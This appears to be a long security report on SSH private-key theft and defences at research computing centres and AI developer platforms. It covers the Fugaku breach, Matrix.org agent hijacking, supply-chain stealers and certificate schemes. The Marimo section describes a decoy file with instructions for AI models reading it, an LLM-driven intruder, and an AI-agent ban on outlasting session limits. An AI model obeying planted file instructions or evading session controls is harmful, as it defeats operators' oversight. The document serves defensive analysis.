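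Users were discussing the illegal access to RIKEN's Fugaku supercomputer before RIKEN announced it publicly. 钱 (2026), in *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes posts on X from 15 November about a warning email to account holders. Some of the posts mentioned stolen keys. RIKEN confirmed the next day that it had sent the email, but said it was still investigating whether any information had leaked.

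RIKEN revoked all users' public keys, so nobody could log in to Fugaku with an existing key. This was sensible even though the intruder hadn't used one to get in. Someone with administrator access could have added their own public key to any number of accounts, and revoking every key is much easier than working out which ones don't belong. Some researchers may also have used the same key for Fugaku and another centre, in which case a stolen copy would have given access to Fugaku too.

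But revoking keys on Fugaku did not stop the 430 stolen credentials from working at other institutions. Only those institutions or the users themselves could block them. RIKEN contacted the affected users individually and asked them to cancel their keys at each destination and make new ones, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026), a reprint from the technology site TechnoEdge. This works only if each researcher reads the email, remembers every server that accepts the key, and can still log in there, and some won't meet all three conditions.

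A centre that still has the original key files can extract the public keys without the users' help, because OpenSSH's current format leaves the public key readable. It can then send the public keys to its partners, who can add them to a revocation list the same afternoon. Older encrypted files are harder because the public key isn't readable in them, but the matching public key file is often in the same directory.

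On the day news of the intrusion at Fugaku broke, Kyoto University decided to require multi-factor login so that nobody could enter its own supercomputer with a private key stolen there. 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026) reports this, citing Nikkei Asia. With a second factor required, a stolen key isn't enough by itself, so the university doesn't have to wait for users to act or know which keys are affected. The report doesn't cover how long the change took or how the university handled automated jobs that can't supply a second factor.

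ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026) adds that RIKEN switched off the public dashboard. RIKEN also briefed the police in Saitama and Hyogo prefectures and promised an investigation committee with outside experts.

### A combination of settings

For the first two weeks, the intruder appeared to have used a software flaw. RIKEN's November notice did not identify the exact method, but the first remedy it listed was fixing "the exploited software vulnerability".

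On 3 December RIKEN corrected this in a report to a science ministry committee, saying that the intruder had exploited a combination of settings rather than a software flaw. TechnoEdge covered the report on 4 December, and GameBusiness.jp reprinted the article the next day as *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026). According to the article, installing updates would not have kept the intruder out.

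RIKEN hasn't published the settings, so other centres can't check whether they have the same ones. It plans to separate its public services from the management network, rebuild the affected servers and rearrange the network, which suggests that the server behind the dashboard could reach systems that a public web page didn't need. If internal systems send the figures out to the dashboard, its web server never has to connect inwards.

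This sort of problem is hard to find in advance, because vulnerability scans mostly look for software with known flaws, and each of the settings may have seemed harmless when examined alone. RIKEN R-CCS (2021), the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, listed regular vulnerability scans and minimal privileges among its practices in a security white paper. On 5 November, five days before the intrusion began, Japan's national cybersecurity office warned organisations that attackers were searching public websites on a large scale, probably with AI, and told them to check what they exposed to the internet. RIKEN used AI to go through the logs after the intrusion, but hasn't said whether the intruder used it.

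After the first notice, Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, said that because the intruder had reached several servers, someone needed to check whether RIKEN had properly separated its important internal systems from those open to the internet. The December report largely supports his concern.

Limited security spending may have contributed to the intrusion. Fugaku's operating budget for the 2026 financial year is about 14 billion yen (roughly 88 million dollars), of which about 13 billion goes on electricity, utilities and other running costs. RIKEN told Nikkei Asia that its security spending was small by comparison. Examining how dozens of settings work together requires paid staff, though these figures don't show that more money would have prevented the intrusion.

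Research groups with private keys on Fugaku were exposed regardless of the cause. A user could have kept her laptop secure and fully updated and still lost her key because of a web page she had never used. Not storing the key on the cluster would have protected her, as would setting the destination server to accept it only from Fugaku's addresses and only for one fixed command. The address limit would have failed, however, while the intruder could still connect from inside Fugaku.

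When RIKEN reported on 3 December, it had still not identified the outside systems that the intruder tried to enter or disclosed whether any of them had been breached. It had found no specific evidence that research results had leaked, though research files were among the data at risk. Fugaku remained offline, with no date for its return.

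## Company incidents involving hijacked agents or exposed cluster keys

The intruder at Fugaku collected key files and didn't need anyone's SSH agent. The best-documented case of agent hijacking is from Matrix.org, which develops an open messaging standard and runs the largest server that uses it. In 2019, an intruder there started on an outdated build server and gained root access to 19 machines, mostly by waiting for one developer to log in and then hijacking that developer's SSH agent.

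### The trap on a test machine

Matrix.org left its old data centre at short notice in 2017. It employed nobody to run servers at the time, so the developers set up the new ones themselves. They kept default settings that allowed root logins and agent forwarding over SSH. They also ran a public copy of Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, and missed a security update for it.

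On 13 March 2019 the intruder used a known flaw in Jenkins to run commands. From there they got into an old Mac Pro on which the project tested its phone apps. The Mac accepted SSH connections from the internet, so the intruder added a key to it and could return at any time. They also left a program there that worked like this:

1. It waited for someone to log in to the account that Jenkins used.
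2. If that person had forwarded an agent, it used the agent to try to log in as root on as many other servers as possible.
3. Wherever this worked, it added the intruder's public key to the root account.

At 12:32 GMT on 4 April, three weeks after the break-in, a member of the team logged in to the Mac for maintenance. They had agent forwarding on so they could reach other machines from there, and the program installed most of the intruder's keys. The next day the intruder hijacked a second developer's agent on a production server and got into two more machines.

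Several of the developers had followed the usual advice to forward an agent only to machines you trust. They trusted their own servers, so they turned forwarding on only for addresses ending in matrix.org. But one of those servers was an old Mac that anyone on the internet could connect to. A researcher who turns forwarding on for every machine at her university takes the same risk.

A confirmation prompt for each signature would have been more likely to stop this program than to stop an intruder who needs only one login. The program needed a signature for every server it entered, and most people would start to get suspicious after several prompts.

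The team didn't notice either hijacking. On 9 April, a security researcher who had found the old Jenkins through Google told them about it. While updating it the next day, they found a public key they didn't recognise in authorized_keys2, the second file that OpenSSH reads by default. The key wasn't in their own list of keys.

### How the intruder got back in

Early on 11 April the team removed the intruder's keys and locked down SSH. They then rebuilt the servers from scratch, with new passwords and keys. In *We have discovered and addressed a security breach* (2019), Matrix.org warned users that the intruder might have been able to read unencrypted messages, password hashes and access tokens. The main server was running again by 1 a.m. on 12 April. Around 7 a.m., the team found that the intruder had replaced the project's website.

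The intruder pointed matrix.org at a page of their own without breaking into the new servers. They used an access key they still had for Cloudflare, the company that managed the project's web addresses. The staff thought they had replaced this key, but when they selected the shared administrator account in Cloudflare's settings and pressed the button to change its key, it changed the personal key of the person who was logged in instead.

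Most of the old servers had held a copy of the project's configuration files, which contained unencrypted passwords and access keys, so the intruder had many credentials to try. Ruth's token for the checkpoint store poses the same kind of problem, because it would still work even if a centre removed every SSH key she had ever used and rebuilt every node.

The intruder also posted a list of the project's weaknesses on GitHub. *The Problem with SSH Agent Forwarding* (2019) quotes one entry, in which the intruder claimed that "complete compromise could have been avoided" if the project had banned agent forwarding. This is probably right, though someone patient enough to wait three weeks might have found another route.

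Matrix.org then made these changes, among others:

- It turned off agent forwarding on all its servers and told staff to connect through a relay, as ProxyJump does.
- It took SSH off the public internet and began moving it behind a private network and jump hosts, with a second factor.
- For regular copying between servers, it recommended a separate key that is stored on the server and can do only that job.
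- It moved the lists of authorized keys to a directory that ordinary users can't change.
- It decided that nobody should log in as root over SSH.

The last change matters most against this attack. An administrators-only key directory stops an intruder with an ordinary user's account, but the program on the Mac was logging in as root, which can edit any file.

### Keys that the GPU provider holds

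Brev is an NVIDIA service for renting and managing GPU machines in the cloud. NVIDIA told customers that it had found unauthorised activity on the platform between 4 and 20 October 2026, and that the intruder may have obtained the SSH key that Brev sets up for access to their virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, the company replaced the keys on customers' machines and found no evidence of misuse. HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026) adds that NVIDIA has fixed the security hole but hasn't disclosed how the intruder got in or how far the breach went.

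On many clusters, a break-in like this would expose much less. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that runs a cluster for researchers, has its users supply their own key pair. Its *What is SSH* explains that the private key stays on the user's computer and only the public key goes on the cluster. Someone who copied every authorized_keys file on that cluster couldn't use them to log in anywhere.

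Brev, by contrast, downloads a private key to the user's laptop when they log in to its command-line tool, according to NVIDIA's *Getting started*. Users who have trouble with the key can download it again from the Brev website, according to NVIDIA's *CLI SSH authentication macOS*, so NVIDIA almost certainly keeps a copy. If it does, a single break-in at NVIDIA could expose the keys of many customers, including those whose laptops were secure. A passphrase wouldn't prevent this, because customers can add one only to their own copy.

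This arrangement does make it easier to recover from a leak. NVIDIA could replace the keys on customers' machines itself, whereas RIKEN had to email researchers and rely on them to remember every server that accepted their keys.

But NVIDIA can replace keys only on machines it manages. Its guide suggests adding the Brev public key to GitHub or GitLab so that the rented machine can fetch code. Customers who did this need to delete the old key from the code host themselves, or a thief could still use it to fetch their code. They should also check authorized_keys for unfamiliar keys on any machine that was running in October. NVIDIA's *Advanced commands* shows how users can register their own keys, but Brev still manages its key alongside them, so adding a key doesn't reduce the risk.

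The finding of no misuse is only mildly reassuring. NVIDIA can search its own platform's logs, but each customer's machine keeps its own record of SSH logins, and a login with a stolen key looks much like one by the customer. Some indirect evidence suggests the intruder may have wanted something else. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October, plus Brev and two others added in early November. In the incidents with public details, the intruders were looking for stored credentials, especially ones that give access to AI models. In two cases that Read and McCarthy traced for the security company Wiz, the intruders tried keys for AI services within 30 minutes of stealing them. NVIDIA had released no technical details when Read and McCarthy added Brev to the list, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it belonged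 to the same campaign.

### Eight seconds from a notebook to a jump host

Marimo is a notebook program that researchers use to write and run Python code in a web browser. Such notebooks often run on machines with GPUs and cloud credentials. Older versions of Marimo let anyone who could connect to the notebook's terminal run commands without logging in. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found an attacker using the flaw less than ten hours after its disclosure in April 2026.

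In September Sysdig described a much more skilled intruder. Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, sets out the route:

1. The intruder opened a command line through the flaw and collected cloud credentials from the notebook's environment variables and from a database that the application used.
2. They used one of these, an Amazon access key, to fetch an SSH private key from Secrets Manager, Amazon's service for storing passwords and keys.
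3. They logged in to an internet-facing jump host with that private key.

According to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), the intruder connected at 18:57:22 and logged in to the jump host at 18:57:30. But they had first connected at 12:52 and spent about four hours writing and debugging the scripts that ran in those eight seconds, so a defender watching the notebook would have had most of an afternoon to react. The whole session lasted nine hours and included more than 850 commands.

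The system was almost certainly a decoy, although both articles read as though the victim was a real organisation. Sysdig had planted a file in the vulnerable container with instructions for any AI model reading it to repeat a hidden marker, which Sysdig could hardly have done on someone else's machine. Sysdig also recorded the login on the jump host to the second, so it probably controlled that host too.

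The case is still good evidence of what a capable intruder does with a notebook. It can't show how often a real notebook's credentials give access to an SSH key, because Sysdig presumably planted the key as bait.

Sysdig had used the hidden marker to identify every AI-driven attacker it had profiled exploiting this flaw, but this intruder viewed the file twice without repeating the marker. Sysdig concluded that a person was typing. In May, Sysdig had watched an attacker using a language model take the same route through Secrets Manager to a jump host, then copy an internal database in under two minutes. That system may well have been a decoy too.

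Neither attacker needed a researcher's laptop or a forwarded agent. Keeping an SSH key in a secrets service is safer than leaving it in a home directory only if the notebook's own credentials can't fetch the key, so Sysdig recommends restricting those credentials.

### MEDUSA and the missing cases

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its page on SSH hijacking, *Remote Service Session Hijacking* (2020), covers intruders who take over a user's existing connection or agent instead of logging in with stolen credentials. The page lists only one example, a Linux rootkit called MEDUSA.

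The rootkit MEDUSA isn't a very clear example of agent hijacking. MITRE says it can "capture SSH credentials via SSH hijacking", but an intruder who hijacks an agent doesn't need to capture a credential. MITRE's separate entry on the rootkit (MITRE ATT&CK, 2025) lists credential logging among its abilities and names a hacking group, UNC3886, that uses it. According to Intezer's *OrBit (Re)turns*, OrBit, a rootkit reportedly built from MEDUSA's code, records passwords from SSH logins. MEDUSA may therefore record passwords in roughly the way Stakkato's altered SSH program did in 2004. UNC3886 does favor credentials. In a report published by Google Cloud, the security company Mandiant describes the group using previously unknown software flaws where it couldn't get in through existing accounts.

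Matrix.org is therefore the only case here in which an intruder clearly hijacked forwarded agents. MITRE's short list doesn't show that the technique is rare, because it generally covers named groups, malware and campaigns, and the Matrix.org intruder was none of these. Miller, who designed OpenSSH's agent restrictions, called the agent a frequent target and may know of incidents that never became public. Still, one clear case in seven years is not many for an attack that is this easy for anyone with root on a shared machine.

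Poor logging probably explains a lot of this, since a hijacked connection looks like an ordinary login in the destination server's log. MITRE suggests detecting the hijacking itself by watching for a program that opens another user's agent socket, or for SSH connections that don't match a login. Few sites are likely to record access to sockets, and an intruder with root can turn the recording off. Some existing alerts may also have stopped working, because they monitor /tmp and OpenSSH moved its agent sockets out of that directory last year.

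Matrix.org might never have discovered its intruder if they had only used the hijacked agents and left no keys behind. Even with the keys there, it took an outsider's tip about Jenkins. Intruders who plant keys are easier to catch, which is one reason such cases turn up more often. For example, SANS reports that in March 2026 someone broke into a cloud machine belonging to an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and added an SSH key to keep their access.

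Companies also disclose very little. Of the first nine platforms on Read and McCarthy's list, only Zeabur had published a full account by the end of October, and Railway a preliminary one. Matrix.org was unusually open, but it had less to hide because the intruder had already made the weaknesses public, as SecurityWeek's *Attacker Offers Advice to Matrix.org After Hacking Its Systems* describes.

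Agent hijacking may also be less common than the theft of key files. An attacker who could collect 233 unprotected keys at Fugaku had little reason to wait for users to log in. If so, hijacking should become more common as researchers stop leaving keys on clusters.

Poor logging looks like the main reason so few incidents are on record, though non-disclosure and actual rarity probably both play some part. One case is not enough to estimate a rate. A research centre could start to measure it with its own decoy. Every morning, a script would log in to the login node with a forwarded agent holding a key that opens only one closely watched server. The script would never log in to that server itself, so any login there would mean that someone had hijacked the agent.

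## What malware on developers' machines takes from SSH

If a program on Ruth's laptop copies her keys, an intruder doesn't have to wait for her to log in somewhere. Software she runs normally has her permissions, so it can read her .ssh directory without exploiting any flaw. Attackers have hidden programs that copy keys in several packages that AI developers install, and security companies have published analyses of the code.

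### Packages that copy the .ssh directory

From 25 to 30 December 2022, a credential stealer reached people who installed the nightly build of PyTorch, an experimental version of the machine learning toolkit. PyTorch kept one of its components, torchtriton, on its own package index but hadn't registered the name on PyPI, the main public index for Python software. Someone else registered it and uploaded a malicious package, which the standard installer fetched because it gave PyPI priority. As *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) notes, the attacker didn't have to compromise PyTorch's source code or build systems.

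According to Ducklin's *PyTorch*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, the program took details of the machine, environment variables, Git settings, SSH keys and up to 1,000 small files from the home directory. SecurityWeek reports that the program uploaded every file in .ssh under 99,999 bytes. Private keys are at most a few kilobytes, so they all fell below the limit. The SSH client's configuration file and known_hosts are in the same directory, so the thief usually also got a list of servers to try.

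The program sent everything out disguised as DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find a server's address. Ducklin points out that some networks strictly filter other outgoing traffic but not DNS lookups. An Ed25519 key file is about 400 bytes, so a handful of lookups could carry it. The program encrypted the data with a key stored in the program, so anyone who recorded the lookups in transit could also read the data.

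The malicious file ran only on 64-bit Linux, so Ruth's laptop would have been safe if it was a Mac. Her home directory on a cluster would still have been exposed, including the unprotected key she had copied there for her nightly script.

No public count of infected machines exists. iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack* cites an average of about 2,700 torchtriton downloads a week, which gives only a rough idea of the scale. The malware contained a notice saying its author was looking for vulnerable companies and would delete the data afterwards. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports the objection that an ethical hacker would have left SSH keys alone. The author's motive makes little difference to someone whose key was copied, because they can't check whether the copy was deleted.

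LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programs one interface to more than 100 language models, had two such compromises in 2026. In March a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used, and through it gained the ability to publish LiteLLM releases. The two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*.

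This stealer targeted more SSH files. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* lists private keys, authorized_keys, known_hosts and the client configuration, from every home directory on the machine, including root's. StepSecurity also lists the server's host keys, which normally only root can read. Anyone who has them can impersonate the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) also lists shell history files, which record the commands a user has typed. Those commands often include the name of a cluster and the user's account on it, so hashing known_hosts would have hidden very little.

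The March malware could also attack clusters without using SSH. Many companies run their GPU machines with Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster. If the malware was running inside a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to list every node and install a backdoor on each, according to HiddenLayer.

TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that in August the security company CloudSEK put the damage at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines. Neither figure is a count of machines. SOCRadar says the exposure began before the 40 minutes when LiteLLM's bad releases were on PyPI, so some of these victims may never have installed them.

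*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second compromise, in October, to an internal tool's master key, which LiteLLM had published by accident in May. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the company removed the file and noted that it needed to revoke the key, but nobody did. An attacker used the key on 10 October and published a malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October. The research centre made a similar mistake when it locked Ruth's password but left her keys working.

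*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two programs found in that release. Both ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for code that didn't use LiteLLM. One collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and tokens for AI tools. The other repeated the collection every hour and ran any code the attacker supplied, so the attacker could also collect files that the first program had missed.

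This is particularly bad on a cluster, where many researchers keep their Python installation in the shared home directory. A malicious package there would run on every node where one of that researcher's jobs started Python.

The release stayed on PyPI for a little under two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Automated builds often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of machines that downloaded it could be much lower.

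Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that spread through npm, the package registry for JavaScript. They steal credentials from developers' machines and use them to publish infected versions of other packages. Researchers who write only Python can still be exposed, because many AI coding tools are installed through npm.

The wave that began on 4 August 2026 reached more than 800 packages in about 15 hours. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, counted 469 locations in the worm's search list, up from 189 in the version whose source code TeamPCP released in May. The total combines separate lists for three operating systems, so the worm searches at most 290 locations on any one machine (the Linux figure). Datadog found that the released source code already took SSH private keys, the client configuration and known_hosts.

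On a shared server, the more important change is that the August version searches every user's home directory if it has permission, whereas earlier versions read only the current user's files. An administrator who installed an infected package as root on a login node could have exposed the keys of everyone at the centre.

GitGuardian doesn't say how many machines the August wave infected. Cycode reports that keyv, the first infected package, has about 127 million downloads a week, but warns that this measures reach, not infections.

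### How a bad editor extension kept its access

In October 2026 an attacker took the opposite approach and put a key onto people's machines. On 29 October the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, offered modified versions of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic hadn't made them, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, describes how release 2.1.313 tried to give the attacker lasting access:

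1. It added the attacker's public key to the authorized_keys file on the user's own computer.
2. It tried to turn on the computer's SSH server, which is off by default on a Mac.
3. It opened an SSH connection out to the attacker's machine, and the attacker could use this tunnel to connect back in. Home routers and company firewalls usually block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones.
4. It set the operating system to start the tunnel again after a restart. Background scripts retried about every 60 seconds, as Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) relays from the company's notice.

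The second step usually failed on a Mac. The extension first checked whether the SSH server was off, but macOS requires administrator rights for that check. When the check was refused, the extension treated the server as already running and didn't turn it on, so the tunnel led to a closed port. Cursor also says in its updated notice that errors in the code made the backdoor fail except in very rare circumstances, such as when someone had started Cursor with administrator rights.

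The attacker's key still went into the file. That left a Mac open to the attacker if its owner already allowed remote logins or allowed them later. Uninstalling the extension doesn't remove the key. Hall advises people to look for the key's fingerprint rather than its comment, which was made to look like part of a monitoring service and which an attacker can easily change.

If the backdoor had worked on Ruth's laptop, the passphrase on her main key wouldn't have been much protection, because the attacker would have been logged in as Ruth, with access to the SSH agent where she unlocks that key every morning.

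### A program that tries the keys it finds

An attacker who steals a key still needs to know which machines accept it. SSH-Snake, a free program released in January 2024, finds those machines automatically. Its developer presented it as a tool for mapping how far an intruder could spread through a network from one machine. In *SSH-Snake*, an analysis for Sysdig, Hernández (2024) describes how the program searches a machine for private keys, collects likely destinations from places such as the shell history, and tries to log in to them. It repeats the process on each machine it gets into.

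SSH-Snake therefore tests the actual keys, which Schechter and colleagues didn't do when they mapped known_hosts files.

Criminals were using SSH-Snake within weeks. Sysdig found a server where one group stored the program's output, including credentials, the addresses of targets and victims' shell histories. The group had about 100 victims in February 2024, and the number was growing. It had broken into many of them through known flaws in Confluence, a program for shared team documents, before running SSH-Snake. Sysdig doesn't say how many victims the group reached with a stolen key.

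SSH-Snake doesn't save itself to disk, so a scan for malicious files can easily miss it, and defenders learned to watch for what such a program does instead. Hernández recommends alerts for commands that search for private keys and for SSH connections to machines outside an approved list. The second alert would go off constantly on a login node, because researchers connect from there to many different machines. It should work better on compute nodes, where a job has few good reasons to open an SSH connection to another institution.

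### Keys collected, stolen and used

| Malware | SSH files it looks for | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Everything in .ssh under 99,999 bytes | About 2,700 downloads in an average week |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Private keys, authorized_keys, known_hosts, configuration, host keys | More than 2,500 organisations |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | SSH keys, and anything else through the backdoor | About 49,000 downloads |
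| Shai-Hulud, August 2026 | Private keys, configuration, known_hosts | More than 800 packages |
| SSH-Snake, 2024 | Private keys, shell history | About 100 victims |

The middle column's entries are well established because analysts can read them from the code. Model files can carry similar code. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) tests a detection tool on models that read a private key and send it to another machine, or add a line to authorized_keys. These were demonstrations, but researchers often load downloaded models directly on GPU machines, which also store the keys for jobs inside the cluster.

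There is less evidence of actual theft, but still plenty. The security company Hudson Rock examined a 195-terabyte file of material from the March compromise, and TechRadar lists SSH keys among the kinds of credentials taken. The SSH-Snake group's server held its victims' credentials.

Security Boulevard (2025) reports 33,185 different secrets from an earlier Shai-Hulud wave, in 2025. Of these, 3,760 still worked when researchers checked. The total covers every kind of credential. SSH keys are harder to check than most because a full test would require logging in to somebody else's machine.

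No public report appears to connect a key stolen by any of this malware to a login on a GPU cluster. The closest evidence concerns cloud credentials. About four and a half hours after the October release of LiteLLM, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised this as a common scheme in which criminals run AI services at the victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

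An attacker with thousands of victims will probably start with whatever is easiest to turn into money. A program can test a cloud credential with one request, while an SSH key takes more work and may only give access to an account with a long job queue. Someone who wanted a particular company's model weights would search the same stolen data differently. A few logins with stolen keys could easily have gone unnoticed.

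### Which protections would have helped

Waiting before installing new releases would have prevented most of these infections. PyPI blocked the March versions of LiteLLM after about 40 minutes and the October version in under two hours, and the bad extension was available for about 11 hours. Anyone who installed only releases at least two days old would have avoided all of them. A one-week wait would have been enough for torchtriton too. Some package managers can enforce a delay. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so it needs exceptions, and people who install nightly builds usually want the newest version.

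LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version in October, so checking signatures wouldn't have helped. The company normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week, to publish more often, it had relaxed the rule and let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Either keeping the old rule or revoking the leaked key in May would probably have stopped the release.

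The August version of Shai-Hulud started from an install script. Since version 12, npm has blocked these scripts by default, so users with a current version were safe from that route unless they had turned them back on. Updating Confluence would have closed the SSH-Snake group's main way into its victims' systems.

A strong passphrase would have made copied key files useless to torchtriton, or to any other malware that copies files once and doesn't stay on the machine. It does much less against malware that stays, like LiteLLM's hourly backdoor, which could fetch code to record the passphrase or use the agent. With a hardware-bound key, such malware could only try to get signatures from the key. For the key that Ruth's nightly script uses, the address and command limits in authorized_keys are the best protection.

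The SANS Internet Storm Center advises people to rebuild affected machines after an infection rather than clean them. Its advice for credentials is to "revoke, do not merely rotate" them. For SSH, that means deleting the old key's line from every authorized_keys file as well as making a new key.

At least one victim of the March compromise seems not to have revoked all of its stolen keys. According to TechRadar, the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of them nearly five months later and found that they still worked, although the organisation insisted that it had replaced them.

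## Results from sites that replaced or monitored long-lived keys

If the keys stolen in the LiteLLM compromise had expired after a day, nobody would have had to remember to revoke them, and they wouldn't have worked five months later. Several research centres and companies now issue short-lived SSH certificates to avoid this problem. They have published a lot about how their systems work and what users must do, but very little about how many break-ins the change has prevented.

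### A certificate login

Suppose Ruth's research centre switches to certificates. Her first login of the day then goes like this:

1. Ruth runs a small program on her laptop. It sends her public key to the centre and opens a sign-in page in her browser.
2. She signs in with her password and a second factor, such as a code from her phone.
3. The centre checks that she is still a user and looks up which accounts on the cluster she may use.
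4. The signing authority, a service with a private key of its own, signs a block of data that contains Ruth's public key, the names of those accounts, a serial number and an expiry time. This signed block is the certificate, and the program saves it next to her private key.
5. When she connects to the cluster, her SSH client sends the certificate instead of the bare public key and signs the login data with her private key as usual.
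6. The server checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the certificate names the account she asked for, and that it hasn't expired. It also checks the signature from her private key.

Sheridan points out in *Managing SSH Access Without Managing SSH Keys* that the server needs only the authority's public key to do this. The certificate isn't secret and is useless without Ruth's private key. Once it expires, her private key no longer works at the centre until someone signs in as her again.

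*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes almost the same sequence for Isambard-AI, an AI research supercomputer in Bristol, UK. Users have a separate Linux account for each project, and the certificate lists the accounts for their active projects. When a project ends, its account should therefore drop out of the next day's certificate without anyone editing a file on the cluster.

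### Certificates at research centres

NERSC, a large computing centre run for the US Department of Energy, used to let users register keys they had made themselves, which never expired. NERSC's slides *Using sshproxy* mark that method as "not allowed any more". Users now run the sshproxy program and type their password followed by a six-digit code, or sign in through their home institution. According to NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*, they receive a key and certificate that work for 24 hours by default.

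A researcher can also use the program to get a key for a group's shared account, but she has to sign in as herself. If Ruth's group kept its datasets at NERSC, she would lose access to the shared account within about a day of losing her own login, and nobody would have to pick out her key from six others.

In the slides, sshproxy creates the private key at NERSC and the user downloads it. CSCS has deprecated the same method and now tells users to create the key on their own machine and send only the public half. The download is less risky than it was at Brev because the key stops working after a day, but there is little reason to send a private key over the network when signing a public one works just as well.

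CSCS (2022) presented its second factor and new SSH access to users in a December webinar. Its certificates last either one day or one minute, and a user can create up to five a day. Users can also list their valid certificates and immediately revoke any of them on all CSCS systems. If Ruth saw a certificate she hadn't requested, she would know that someone else could sign in as her.

Isambard-AI's certificates last 12 hours, so users must sign in each day they use it. *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, the guide from BriCS, which runs the machine, bans terminal sessions that keep running on a login node after the user disconnects, because they would outlast the certificate. The ban explicitly includes attempts by AI agents to get around the time limit. Staff may end such sessions without warning. This affects the many researchers who rely on tmux, though they can still submit long jobs to the scheduler.

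Other centres combine short-lived credentials with central management of public keys. In Finland, users of the Roihu supercomputer register their public keys through a web portal, and the cluster stores them outside users' home directories. According to CSC's *SSH keys*, users must also get a certificate every 24 hours. RWTH Aachen in Germany sets time limits without using certificates. Keys in its central portal expire after 12 months, and users can't register an expired key again. They must also enter a password and second factor when they first log in, and can then use the key alone for a limited period, currently 10 hours.

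| Centre | What the user logs in with | How long it lasts | How often the user signs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | Key with a certificate | 24 hours by default | Once a day |
| CSCS | Key with a certificate | 1 day or 1 minute | Once a day for most people |
| Isambard-AI | Key with a certificate | 12 hours | Once a day |
| Roihu | Registered key with a certificate | 24 hours | Once a day |
| RWTH Aachen | Registered key | 12 months | Every 10 hours of use |

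Aachen's method would have blocked the key from Ruth's old laptop because she returned that laptop two years ago. It gives less protection against a recent theft. A thief with her key could log in without a second factor during the 10-hour period, unless that period applies only to the address Ruth connected from.

### Agent forwarding at the same centres

These centres have shortened key lifetimes but still tell people to forward their agents. NERSC's recommended configuration turns on agent forwarding for its login and data transfer machines. By following it, Ruth would let anyone with root on those machines use every key in her agent, including keys for other institutions that may never expire.

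*Connecting to Isambard*, GW4 Isambard's guide for an earlier machine, told users to make an ordinary key and add a block of settings that forwarded their agent. As written, the first line applies the block to every server the user connects to, not only Isambard's. For the new Isambard system, BriCS still tells users of MobaXterm, a Windows SSH program, to tick "Allow agent forwarding". Users who only need to pass through a jump host could use ProxyJump instead.

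### What daily sign-ins cost users

Signing in takes perhaps half a minute a day, or a little under two hours per researcher over a year of 220 working days. People mind the interruptions more than the short time would suggest, and some look for ways to avoid them.

One such workaround is sshproxy-rust, a third-party program that stores both the NERSC password and the secret that generates the six-digit codes, so it can get a new certificate without the user's phone. Malware that can run this program as the user could probably do the same every day, and the 24-hour limit would then achieve very little. Users can also end up in this position by following NERSC's own guide, which lists password managers that generate the codes on the same computer and explains how to make Apple's built-in one fill in both the password and the code on websites.

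Expired or missing certificates can also confuse users. At NERSC, neither the client nor the server displays a message when a key has expired, so the first sign is an unexpected password prompt. MobaXterm silently fails to connect to Isambard-AI when the certificate is missing. These problems are small, but they create support work and get users into the habit of typing passwords whenever a prompt appears.

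In *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, NERSC staff call the introduction of a second factor a success and report that the social problems were harder than the technical ones. They credit sshproxy with reducing the burden on users and staff and making the second factor fit better with scientific work.

This is fairly good evidence that a large centre can make the change and keep its users, but it doesn't show whether the change reduces break-ins. None of these centres appears to have published the number of stolen logins before and after the change. Even a fall at NERSC would be hard to attribute to the short-lived keys alone, because NERSC introduced them together with the second factor.

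### Jobs that run without a person

Automated jobs can't supply a second factor, so every centre has to make an exception for them or ban them. NERSC reviews each request for a longer-lived key individually. It already offered longer lifetimes "with authorization" in its first slides on sshproxy (NERSC, 2019). The Digital Research Alliance of Canada instead sends automated logins to special restricted nodes.

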